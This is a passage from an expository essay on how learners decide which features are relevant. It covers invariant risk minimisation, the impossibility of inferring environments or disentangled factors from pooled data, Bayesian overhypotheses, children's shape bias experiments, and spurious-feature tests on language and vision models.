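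A simple numerical example shows why pooling leads to the wrong feature. Rainfall ($X_1$) affects the height of a river ($Y$, the target), which affects the reading on a gauge ($X_2$). The rainfall and the other influences on the river each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the gauge's error always has variance 1. The best prediction of the river's height from both features gives rainfall a weight of 1/11 and the gauge 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. A learner that pools the data will therefore rely almost entirely on the gauge, and its predictions will be useless if the gauge sticks at a million. If the learner uses rainfall alone, the best weight is 1 in both environments. Stability alone is not enough, since always predicting the average height is also a stable rule but predicts poorly.

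*Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, looks for a rule that is both stable and accurate. It learns a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the raw input, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. If $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$, the aim is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

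The learner should minimise the total error using only features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. The shape of the animal should meet this condition, but the colour of the landscape does not, because the probability that a green picture shows a cow differs from country to country.

Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used an approximation called IRMv1:

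$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The second term measures how steeply the error in each environment would change if $w$ moved away from 1. If making all the predictions more confident would reduce the error in one environment, the slope there is not zero and the term adds a penalty. The number $\lambda$ scales the penalty.

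Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured digits. The task, as in the later watermark test, was to say whether a digit was at least 5, but here the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape could predict the label correctly at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test images. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and a network given only grey images scored 73.0% on the test. Choosing features by training accuracy or by simplicity would have favoured colour over shape, because colour predicted the training labels better and was easier to learn.

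Two environments were enough for this test, but the theoretical guarantee for linear models with $d$ input dimensions needs roughly $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $r$ is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. With ten dimensions, that is 19 environments if the representation keeps one direction and seven if it keeps five. Arjovsky and colleagues had no corresponding theorem for nonlinear models. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a later result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that requires more training environments than incidental features. Coloured digits have one incidental feature, but a photograph of a cow has many, including the background, the weather and the camera.

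Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two invented students discuss whether the shape of a digit causes its label. One has heard that the writer's intention comes first and the pixels are its effect. The other answers that a person looked at the pixels and then wrote down the label. If the second student is right, a feature is a cause of the label when the labeller responds to it. The causal view can then cover invented words as well as facts about rolling, because if people say "dax" because of a block's colour, colour is a cause of the label. But the method will then find whatever the labellers respond to, provided they respond to the same thing in every environment.

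### One set of data and two causal stories

Both methods need to know which environment each example came from, and many data sets have no such record. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to infer the environments from the pooled data. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their counterexample needs only two features, which we can take to be the shape and colour of a digit. Each feature has two values, and so does the label. Half the data come from each of two environments, and either of these processes could have produced them:

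- In the *shape process*, shape causes the label, and the two match 75% of the time in both environments. Colour then follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.
- In the *colour process*, colour causes the label, and the two match 85% of the time in both environments. Shape then follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

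After pooling, colour matches the label 85% of the time in the shape process, the average of 80% and 90%. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in the colour process, the average of 80% and 70%. Within each process, colour and shape match the label independently, so we can multiply their probabilities.

| What matches the label | Shape process | Colour process | Share of the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
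| both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

The two labels are equally common in both processes, so the pooled data are identical, however many examples there are. The processes look different only when the environments are separate. With 4,000 pictures, the expected numbers are:

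| What matches the label | Shape process: environments 1 and 2 | Colour process: environments 1 and 2 | Total in either process |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1,200 and 1,350 | 1,360 and 1,190 | 2,550 |
| shape only | 300 and 150 | 240 and 210 | 450 |
| colour only | 400 and 450 | 340 and 510 | 850 |
| neither | 100 and 50 | 60 and 90 | 150 |

In the shape process, shape matches the label in 1,500 of the 2,000 pictures in each environment, while colour matches in 1,600 pictures in the first environment and 1,800 in the second. In the colour process, colour matches in 1,700 pictures in each environment, while shape matches in 1,600 in the first and 1,400 in the second. Someone needs the separate counts for each environment to see which feature is stable, because the totals are the same in both processes.

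Shape and colour were interchangeable in the case of the red cubes and blue balls, but here colour matches the label more often. This difference does not show which feature is relevant. Colour could match more often because it causes the label, or because it happened to follow the label closely in these two environments.

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. Suppose that data pooled from several environments have invariant features $X_v$ and incidental features $X_s$. Then there is another process, whose invariant features $X_v'$ include at least some of $X_s$, that produces the same distribution of inputs and labels. A learner given only the pooled data cannot tell the two processes apart, so it will misidentify the invariant features of at least one.

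To test this, the researchers made two sets of coloured digits, one by each process. The incidental feature matched the label in only 10% of the test images. The methods they tried included EIIL, by Elliot Creager and colleagues, which infers environments automatically.

| Method | Test accuracy when shape was invariant | Test accuracy when colour was invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
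| EIIL, which infers the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, given the environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the invariant feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL first trains an ordinary model, on the assumption that this model will rely on the incidental feature. It then uses the model to divide the data and looks for a different feature that is stable. An ordinary model relies mainly on colour in these data, so the assumption happened to be correct for the first set, where colour was incidental, and EIIL scored well. When colour was the invariant feature, the same assumption was wrong, and EIIL ended up relying on shape.

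Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* They proposed to get around it by assuming that the same feature is more closely related to the label in every environment. They say that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. The assumption seems insufficient by itself, because colour matches the label more often than shape in all four environments above, so both processes satisfy it and still produce the same pooled data. The missing information presumably comes from the assistant model that Chen and colleagues also use, which has to be sensitive to changes of environment.

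### Which extra information is enough

Lin and colleagues showed when auxiliary information $Z$, such as the date and location that often come with a photograph, can replace a full record of the environments. Their method learns a function $\rho$ that sorts the examples into groups using $Z$ alone. It looks for the grouping that maximizes the penalty for unstable features and trains the classifier against that grouping.

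Two conditions have to hold. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty that remains about the label once $X$ is known. The first condition is that no grouping based on $Z$ says anything more about the label once the invariant features are known:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v).$$

The other is that for every incidental feature $X_s^k$, some grouping does say more, by at least a fixed amount $C > 0$:

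$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C.$$

In the cow example, the country a photograph comes from could satisfy both conditions. Once we know the animal's shape, knowing the country doesn't help us judge whether it is a cow. If we know only that the picture is mostly green, knowing the country does help, because grass is a better sign of cows in some countries than in others. Lin and colleagues proved that, under some technical assumptions, their method finds the invariant features when both conditions hold and fails when either does not.

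The conditions rule out some ways of dividing the data. Dividing it at random does not help, because every relation will then look stable. Dividing it by the label itself is worse, because when labels are noisy, the group determines the label but the shape only partly does. Shape will then look unstable, and the method will drop it. Lin and colleagues exclude any $Z$ that is a direct cause or a direct effect of the label. Peters and colleagues likewise allow a researcher to split a single data set only by a variable known not to be an effect of the target, for example because it comes earlier in time.

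These conditions are about causes, so pooled examples cannot confirm them. Someone has to know enough about how the data arose to judge whether a date or a location is suitable. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, models had to recognise types of land cover in Africa from satellite data after training on other continents. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, while the new method scored 62.5% with climate records as $Z$ and 66.1% with latitude and longitude. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate records to climate being directly informative about land cover, which breaks the first condition.

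Another test used photographs of celebrities, in which smiling was correlated with gender. On the worst test environment, ordinary training detected smiles with 47.6% accuracy. The new method also scored 47.6% with one extra annotation, but 67.3% with seven, such as "eyeglasses" and "young". IRM scored 75.0% when the researchers gave it environments based on gender. One of the seven annotations, "high cheekbones", probably did not meet the conditions, since smiling raises the cheeks. The method seems to tolerate some violations in practice. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) builds on this way of learning the groups from auxiliary information.

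### Learning features without any labels

Some researchers have hoped to avoid the problem by finding the features before anyone supplies labels. If a learner could work out from pictures alone that blocks vary in shape, colour and size, it would at least have the right features for describing them. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if each of its numbers corresponds to one such factor.

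Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this too is impossible without an inductive bias. Suppose that pictures of discs vary in size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

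These two numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and they describe every disc completely. A learner that sees only the pictures cannot tell whether someone made them by choosing a size and a brightness or by choosing $u_1$ and $u_2$, although changing $u_1$ alone changes both the size and the brightness. The theorem extends this beyond bell curves. Any independent factors that have a probability density also have infinitely many alternative descriptions with exactly the same distribution, in which every new factor depends on all of the old ones. Such a description is a continuous version of describing blocks by shape and "matching" instead of shape and colour.

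Real pictures might still have structure that a suitable method could exploit, so the researchers also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. The researchers could not identify the good models without labels for the true factors. With the same scoring measure, settings that had worked on one data set did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another only 59% of the time.

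Many successful image models nevertheless learn useful features without labels, and part of the explanation is that people give them information in another form. In *data augmentation*, a program makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it or distorting its colours, and the model learns to represent both copies in the same way. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analysed what this achieves. They call whatever the alterations never change *content*, and whatever the alterations may change *style*. The model $g$ minimises

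$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2\right] - H(g(x)),$$

where $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are two versions of a picture. The first term is small if the model represents them alike. The second rewards the model for spreading its representations out, so that it can't succeed by representing every picture in the same way. Under assumptions that include a chance of change for every style factor, the best such model keeps all the information about content and none about style beyond what content implies.

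The alterations therefore specify what to ignore. The researchers tested several on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot, a hare and a dragon. After training with large crops alone, the representation revealed the background colour almost perfectly but identified the object only 28% of the time. This rose to 42% with colour distortion alone and 97% with both. Cropping had trained the model to ignore position and rotation, and distortion had trained it to ignore colour, which left the kind of object.

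This way of giving instructions can be imprecise. When the researchers rotated whole pictures, they changed the object's position as well as its orientation. von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that the choice of alterations determines what counts as content, and that people should consider this in fields such as medical imaging. A model that learns to ignore colour might miss a rash, even though it will do well at recognising teapots.

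Augmentation requires a person to specify more in advance than IRM does. Someone who distorts the colours in photographs has already decided that colour doesn't matter, but a person can sort photographs by country for IRM without knowing which features will be unstable.

### How well invariance methods work in practice

The results for IRM since 2019 have been mixed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments. It also notes that a relation can be invariant in the whole population without looking invariant in a finite sample. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes IRM's condition as only a proxy for true invariance. The condition requires one classifier to be best in every environment, which is weaker than requiring the label probabilities to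 be the same across environments.

The approximation adds its own problems. According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the intended invariance and is prone to overfitting. The paper's proposed remedy is to imitate a more varied set of environments. Large networks are especially likely to overfit. If a network memorises every training example, its error is close to zero in every environment, so changing the multiplier would not reduce it, and the penalty disappears even if the network relies on colour.

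*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a case study of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM did little better than ordinary training. IRM's benefit also depends on the number of examples and on how common and strong the incidental correlation is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that careful tuning and broader data can matter as much as the choice of algorithm, based on DomainBed and WILDS, two collections of tests for performance in new environments.

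Most of this is evidence against the algorithm rather than the principle. If the environments differ in the right way, a better algorithm might find the stable relation. But Chen and colleagues prove that if an incidental feature has the same relation to the label in all the training environments, no method can distinguish it from an essential one, even with a perfect record of which environment each example came from.

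### Someone has to choose the environments

Poorly chosen groups can also preserve a false relation. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) studies a related method that gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest error. Adapting the paper's example to blocks, suppose that colour has nothing to do with stability, and that red and blue blocks are equally common. In one group, all the red blocks and half the blue ones stay put. In the other, half the red blocks and none of the blue ones do. If the first group has weight $q$, the share of red blocks that stay put is $q + (1-q)/2$, and the share of blue ones is $q/2$. The difference is always one half, so red blocks will seem much more stable whatever the weights are. This happens because the person who made the groups did not separate the blocks that break the pattern from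 those that follow it.

Even a real change of circumstances may lead IRM to discard a relevant feature. If someone tests one box of blocks on a level table and another on a steep ramp, smooth cubes will stay put on the table and slide down the ramp. The relation between shape and stability is then no longer invariant, so IRM would have a reason to drop shape. Arjovsky and colleagues' definition of a valid environment excludes such cases, because it does not allow changes in how the label depends on its causes. But applying that definition requires already knowing that a ramp changes the concept and a coat of paint does not.

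The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whom Lopez-Paz quotes, made the general point in 1989 that to say which features of a problem are relevant is to say which transformations leave the problem essentially the same, and vice versa. A list of suitable environments and a list of relevant features therefore give much the same information.

The environments are often much easier to provide than a list of relevant features. The engineer who could tag 50 relevant features out of 200 had to know something about each one, but a photographer who notes the country where each picture was taken need not have thought of grass or the dozens of other things that vary between countries. In that sense, a record of environments can replace a list of features, and it may deal with incidental features that nobody would have thought to list.

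The photographer has still made a choice. Someone could combine the 4,000 pictures of digits and divide them in half to match either the columns for the shape process or those for the colour process. With the same pictures and labels, IRM would favour shape after one division and colour after the other. A record of where each picture came from would show which division was real, but somebody must first have decided to record the place rather than, for instance, the name of the person who wrote the label.

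## The view that earlier learning supplies relevance

On the fourth view, earlier learning determines which features are relevant. A photographer who records where each picture was taken, for example, has probably learned from earlier pictures that places differ in misleading ways. Similarly, a learner that already has many concepts can expect the features that mattered for them to matter for the next one, as Mitchell's program did when it learned to ignore the age of blocks. A learner with enough past concepts may need only one or two examples of a new one.

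### One marble from a new bag

Goodman described the simplest case in 1955. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some hold only black marbles and the others only white ones. If they then draw one black marble from a new bag, they can reasonably expect the rest of that bag to be black, although one marble would normally be weak evidence about a bag. The inference rests on a belief that every bag in the stack has a single colour, which Goodman called an *overhypothesis*. This belief leaves the new bag's colour open but limits the possibilities to all black, all white, all green and so on.

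Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner could acquire such a belief from data. In their model, two numbers describe a stack of bags. The overall share of black marbles is $\beta$, and $\alpha$ measures how mixed the individual bags are. If $\alpha$ is small, nearly every bag is close to a single colour. If it is large, each bag resembles the stack as a whole. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next one is black is

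$$\frac{\alpha\beta + 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

The learner predicts as if it had already drawn $\alpha$ imaginary marbles from the bag, a fraction $\beta$ of them black, before the real one. When $\alpha$ is small, the real marble counts for more than the imaginary ones. The table gives the probability that the next marble is black when $\beta$ is 0.5 and every marble drawn from the new bag so far has been black.

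| | After 1 marble | After 10 marbles | After 100 marbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$ (nearly uniform bags) | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.9995 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| $\alpha = 10$ (mixed bags) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

A learner that expects uniform bags is as confident after one marble as a learner that expects mixed bags is after a hundred.

The learner has to estimate $\alpha$ from earlier bags. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and the learner draws two marbles from each of 32 bags and finds that every pair matches. Under the model, these 64 marbles are about 2,200 times as probable if $\alpha = 0.1$ as if $\alpha = 1$. If the 64 marbles had come from only two bags, one all black and one all white, the ratio would be about 17. One marble from each of 64 bags would provide no evidence about $\alpha$, because a single marble cannot show whether its bag is mixed. Kemp and colleagues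 therefore predict that, for a fixed number of examples, the best way to teach a learner what categories are like in general is to show it two members of as many categories as possible.

People do seem to reason this way. In 1983 Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked participants to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 invented tribes, in which skin colour was the same throughout each tribe while obesity varied within it. Given one member of a new tribe, the model estimated the share with the same skin colour at 0.99, but it needed data on many more members before it estimated that most were obese. A version that could not learn $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the earlier tribes estimated both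 shares at 0.75.

The model bears on relevance because it keeps a separate $\alpha$ for each feature. Suppose that earlier words for toys each picked out one shape in many colours, so the learner has arrived at $\alpha = 0.1$ for shape and $\alpha = 10$ for colour. Someone now points at a red cube and says "dax". This one example is enough for the learner to favour shape strongly. If there are only two shapes and two colours, equally common overall, the next dax will be a blue cube with probability 0.955 × 0.455, or 0.43, and a red ball with probability 0.045 × 0.545, or 0.025.

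This learner started with no preference between shape and colour. Such a learner cannot tell from red cubes and blue balls alone which feature matters, but here the earlier words showed which one did. They could do so only because the colours and shapes of the objects they named had varied separately. If each earlier word had also applied to only one shape in one colour, $\alpha$ would be small for both features, and the blue cube and the red ball would again be equally likely.

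### Children's preference for shape

In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported that two- and three-year-olds and adults have this kind of expectation about names. They showed people an unfamiliar object, such as a roughly U-shaped piece of wood, called it "a dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. People mostly chose objects of the same shape, even when the size or material differed. Psychologists call this preference the *shape bias*.

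In the review *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson, Smith and colleagues, several of them main contributors to the field, concede that the original experiment had too few participants and too little statistical power by today's standards. But they think thirty years of later work have confirmed the effect. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* (Abdelrahim and Frank, 2024) presents a meta-analysis whose full version combines 486 results from 71 papers. The average preference for shape was 0.55 standard deviations above the level expected without a bias. But results varied enormously between studies, and small studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because journals were more likely to publish positive results.

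A preference for shape could be inborn, so the more important evidence for this view comes from attempts to teach that preference. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, recruited 16 children aged 17 months, who were too young to extend names by shape reliably. Eight came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with objects from four invented categories called "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". The two objects in each category had the same shape but different colours, textures and sizes. The experimenter named each object at least ten times in a session. She also brought out a third object of a different shape, which matched one of the pair in colour and the other in texture, said it was not a zup, for example, and put it away.

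In the eighth week, the experimenter held up one of the training objects and asked for another "zup" from three new objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time and the eight untrained children 36%, about what guessing would give. A week later, when the children heard new names for objects they had never seen, the trained children still chose by shape 70% of the time, compared with 34% for the others. Parents reported that the trained children had learned an average of 41 new object names outside the laboratory over the eight weeks, and the untrained children 14. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

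Parents who had watched the training might have started naming more things at home. Smith and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 24 children in three groups of eight, all of whom came in for weekly sessions.

| Training | Choices for the trained categories | Shape choices for entirely new names |
|---|---|---|
| Named categories, each with one shape | 66% by shape | 65% |
| The same categories without names | 62% by shape | 32% |
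| Named categories, two with one colour each and two with one texture each | 67% by the trained property | 34% |

Every group learned its own categories, but only the children who had learned names for categories whose members shared a shape extended new names by shape. They also learned object names faster than the other two groups. The most informative comparison is with the children taught mixed categories, who heard just as many names but had nothing general to learn, because their four categories had no organising property in common.

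The exact figures deserve little weight, because each group had eight children and the vocabulary counts came from parents. The pattern is still good evidence that a handful of earlier concepts can change which feature a child treats as relevant, and Kucker and colleagues cite later training studies that also found faster vocabulary growth. The meta-analysis is harder to reconcile with this view, because it found no reliable increase in the preference with age. The preference should increase if children learn it from a growing vocabulary, although differences in method between studies could be hiding an increase.

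By the age of three, children expect the name of a solid object to apply to things of the same shape, but the name of a substance, such as sand or paste, to apply to things of the same material. Kemp and colleagues extended their model so that it could sort categories into broader kinds and learn a separate $\alpha$ for each kind. They gave it two examples each of two solid categories and two non-solid ones, without specifying which categories belonged together or how many kinds there were. The model grouped the categories into two kinds, then matched a new solid object by shape and a new substance by material. Children may learn to prefer shape more easily than material. When Larissa Samuelson tried to teach one group of young children to prefer shape and another to prefer material, only the shape training worked.

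### Learned attention or a belief about kinds

Smith and her colleagues explain the preference as trained attention. A child hears many names that each apply to things of similar shape, and eventually hearing a name draws the child's attention to shape. Paul Bloom proposed instead that children think names refer to kinds of thing, and that they use shape because it is good evidence of kind. A chair, for example, has its shape because someone made it to be sat on.

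If Bloom is right, children should also use shape to decide which objects are of the same kind when they hear no name. Diesendruck and Bloom tested this with Hebrew-speaking children in Israel in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?* (2003). They showed each child four unfamiliar objects in turn. For each object, the child chose between three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in material. Some children heard a new name for the object and had to find another with that name. Others had to find one "of the same kind", and the rest had to find one that "goes with" the first. A child who guessed would choose the shape match an average of 1.3 times out of four.

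| Average shape choices out of 4 | Same name | Same kind | Goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 three-year-olds | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 46 two-year-olds | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The earlier studies compared naming only with questions like "which one goes with this?", which made the preference for shape seem specific to names. In another test, 32 three-year-olds learned a fact about each object and had to say which other object it was true of. On average, they chose by shape 2.7 times out of four when the fact was about the kind of object, such as which factory made it, and 2.0 times when it was only about that particular object, such as that it was a present from an uncle.

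These results count heavily against the idea that the preference applies only to names, at least in children of about two and a half and older. They are weaker evidence about where the preference comes from, as Diesendruck and Bloom acknowledge. The children in Smith's study were 19 months old at the end of their training, and those trained without names did not generalise. Children might well learn about shape from names first and apply what they have learned to kinds later. Kemp and colleagues, whose model gives names no special role, suggest that the children trained without names may simply not have realised that the two objects in each pair belonged together.

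The dispute matters for relevance because the two accounts differ on what should happen when a child learns something more informative than shape. A child whose attention has been trained on shape should keep attending to it, whereas one who uses shape because of a belief about kinds should switch to the better evidence. Experiments have found both results. Children relied on shape when the objects had a simple function, such as wiping up water, which depends only on the material. They relied on function when it was specific, such as painting four parallel lines, which an object is unlikely to be able to do by accident. Diesendruck and Bloom take this to mean that children are trying to work out what the maker intended. If so, earlier learning and theories work together, and the child has learned that shape is usually a sign of something more important.

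### A network trained on invented rules

Kemp's model learns which named features matter. A learner might also learn from past problems what a relevant feature looks like in the data, whatever the feature is. In *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, Phua (2026) trained a network called the Neural Rule Inducer to do this. The network receives the examples and statistics about each yes-or-no feature, such as how often it is present among members and among non-members, but never the features' names. It outputs a rule of up to eight "and" clauses joined by "or".

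All the network's training problems were artificial. For each one, a program invented a rule over 6 to 12 features, generated 24 to 48 examples, labelled them by the rule, and then added three incidental features. In half of the examples, each incidental feature was present in 30% of members and 70% of non-members. In the other half, the percentages were reversed. The program then shuffled the two halves together. Phua wanted to teach the network to recognise features that work for some examples and fail for others.

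The planted features probably could not teach this. After shuffling, each is present in half of the members and half of the non-members, so it carries no information about the label. A learner can drop it for that reason without learning anything about features that mislead. Shuffling also destroyed the record of the two environments, which Lin and colleagues showed with coloured digits that a learner needs.

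Phua also tested the network with up to 32 added features that predicted the label but were not part of the rule. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every setting, and was 97.6% with 32 features that each matched the label 90% of the time. Phua concludes that the network ignored the added features. But accuracy can't show this unless the correlation changes between the examples used to find the rule and those used to test it, and Phua doesn't describe such a change. If the correlation stayed the same, a majority vote of three of the added features would have been right 97.2% of the time.

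The more convincing test used 14 real data sets, on subjects such as medical diagnosis, credit and mushrooms. With no further training, the network had to produce a rule for each data set from a fifth of the data. Its average accuracy on the rest was 69.7%, compared with 82.7% for the best of eight methods that trained on each data set separately. It beat all eight on diabetes, with 68.0%. One of its rules there was that patients whose glucose and age are both above the median have the disease. On a data set about the acceptability of cars, it scored 51.2%, while the best method scored 94.2%. Experience with invented rules therefore carries over to real problems to some extent, but on most of them it was much less effective than training on the problem itself.

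### Ambiguous examples given to language models

Language models can draw on much richer earlier learning, since their training text contains countless examples of people sorting things. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Alex Tamkin and colleagues (2022) gave models and people six sorting tasks in which the instructions or examples could leave unclear which feature of a sentence determined its label. Models came close to or exceeded human accuracy only if they were both among the largest and trained on human feedback. Models without such feedback improved greatly after extra training on a few ambiguous tasks, much as the children in Smith's study improved after learning four categories.

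Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which feature a model uses when two fit equally well. They gave GPT-3 models labelled texts in which, for example, sentiment and punctuation both predicted the label perfectly. The models had a strong bias towards sentiment, presumably because people often sort texts by sentiment and hardly ever by punctuation, so the bias would usually be right. An instruction or more suggestive label words often helped steer the models towards the other feature, but could fail when the bias was strong.

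Both studies used models that are now several generations old. A later study, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found that earlier learning could make models that take both images and text do worse than guessing. The researchers began with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They looked for errors caused by something that usually goes with the wrong answer, such as ski poles in a picture of a person walking, or an umbrella in a sunny scene. GPT-4o proposed candidates and people checked them. The researchers then generated pictures with and without the suspect feature, and kept a question only if the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. This left 124 questions, each with a different misleading feature.

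None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on these questions, and random guessing would have scored 40.7%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had selected questions that a strong model got wrong. But the errors show how earlier learning can mislead a model. Ski poles usually do indicate skiing, and a model that had learned nothing about them would not have made the mistake.

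Yang and colleagues then asked whether a model that learns to resist some misleading features will also resist others. They trained two models on generated pictures for about 70% of the features, used another 10% to check progress, and tested the models on features left out of training.

| Training | Qwen: unseen misleading features | Qwen: ordinary questions | Llama: unseen misleading features | Llama: ordinary questions |
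|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Both | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

The gain on unseen features is large, though the test had only about 25 of them. Yang and colleagues think that the models acquired a general skill of examining the whole scene instead of its most suggestive part, and that they lost accuracy on ordinary questions because shortcuts usually work. But the models could instead have learned to avoid obvious answers, since the obvious answer was wrong in every misleading picture. This habit would also carry over to new misleading features and cause errors on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. A test in which the suggestive feature is present and the obvious answer is correct, such as a skier with ski poles,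 would help distinguish the two explanations.

On either explanation, the models learned something about the mix of questions they were likely to get. A model that has learned that pictures are likely to mislead does better on questions with misleading pictures and worse on the rest.

### When past concepts are a guide to new ones

Mitchell thought such transfer reasonable only if people use new concepts much as they used the old ones, and Smith and colleagues set the same condition on their own result. They expect that children could learn other general lessons in the laboratory, but that a lesson would speed up learning at home only if everyday names followed the same pattern. The lesson about shape meets this condition, since most of the first 300 nouns that English-speaking children learn name things that adults judge to be alike in shape. Phua likewise assumes that many real problems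 have short rules of the type the network was trained on. He notes that one of the 14 data sets, about chess endgames, seemed to need more clauses than any training problem had.

A child's surroundings can change what there is to learn. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) found a weaker preference for shape among speakers of Tsimane' in Bolivia, who have less experience of manufactured objects than English speakers in industrialised countries. Nearly all hammers share a distinctive shape, while many different plants have much the same overall shape, so a strong preference for shape would help a child classify manufactured objects but could mislead them about plants.

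A learner also has to decide which past concepts the new one resembles. Suppose that a stack contains cloth bags, all tied with string, and paper bags, all tied with ribbon. Every cloth bag so far has held marbles of a single colour, and every paper bag has held a mixture. The next bag is cloth but tied with ribbon, and the first marble drawn from it is black. The rest are probably black too if the bag's material matters, but one marble is weak evidence about the others if what matters is whether the bag is tied with string or ribbon. This is the same problem as with the red cubes and blue balls, and more bags of the same two types would not solve it. Kemp's extended model can group categories into kinds by whether they are solid, but it would face the same problem if solidity had always occurred with some other feature.

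### Where the first expectation comes from

A learner's first concept cannot draw on earlier ones, as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge. Their model starts with a prior over $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which includes a weak expectation that bags will tend towards a single colour, and they say that overhypotheses do not arise from nothing. They hope that one can keep adding levels until the assumption at the top is simple or general enough that it could plausibly be innate.

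This seems a reasonable answer to the charge of infinite regress. The assumption at the top of their model is not about shape or any other particular feature, and changing its strength has little effect on the results. It is far weaker than the preference for shape that the learner acquires. But it is still an assumption, and Ebtekar and colleagues' count of whole problems shows that every learner needs one.

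The list of features is a stronger assumption than the prior. Kemp and colleagues gave their model shape, colour, texture and size as separate features, and assumed that it could recognise a new shape as a shape and a new colour as a colour. A learner might instead describe blocks by colour and by whether they are "matched", meaning red cubes or blue balls. If it hears one name for cubes of both colours, the members of that category vary in both features, because a red cube is matched and a blue cube is not. The learner looks at each feature separately, so it finds nothing that the members have in common, and it will never acquire a preference for shape, however many such categories it meets.

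Children may not need to start with shape as a separate feature. In simulations that Smith and two colleagues reported in 1997, a learner began with only a sense of how alike things were overall, and came to separate their features by learning categories. Smith and colleagues therefore leave open whether learning names depends on an existing ability to perceive shape or helps create that ability.

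## Whether networks rely on the features people mean

If a child can come to see shape as a separate feature by learning names, an artificial network might also learn from training which features matter. Researchers can check this by training a network on examples in which two features both predict the label, then testing it on examples in which they predict different labels.

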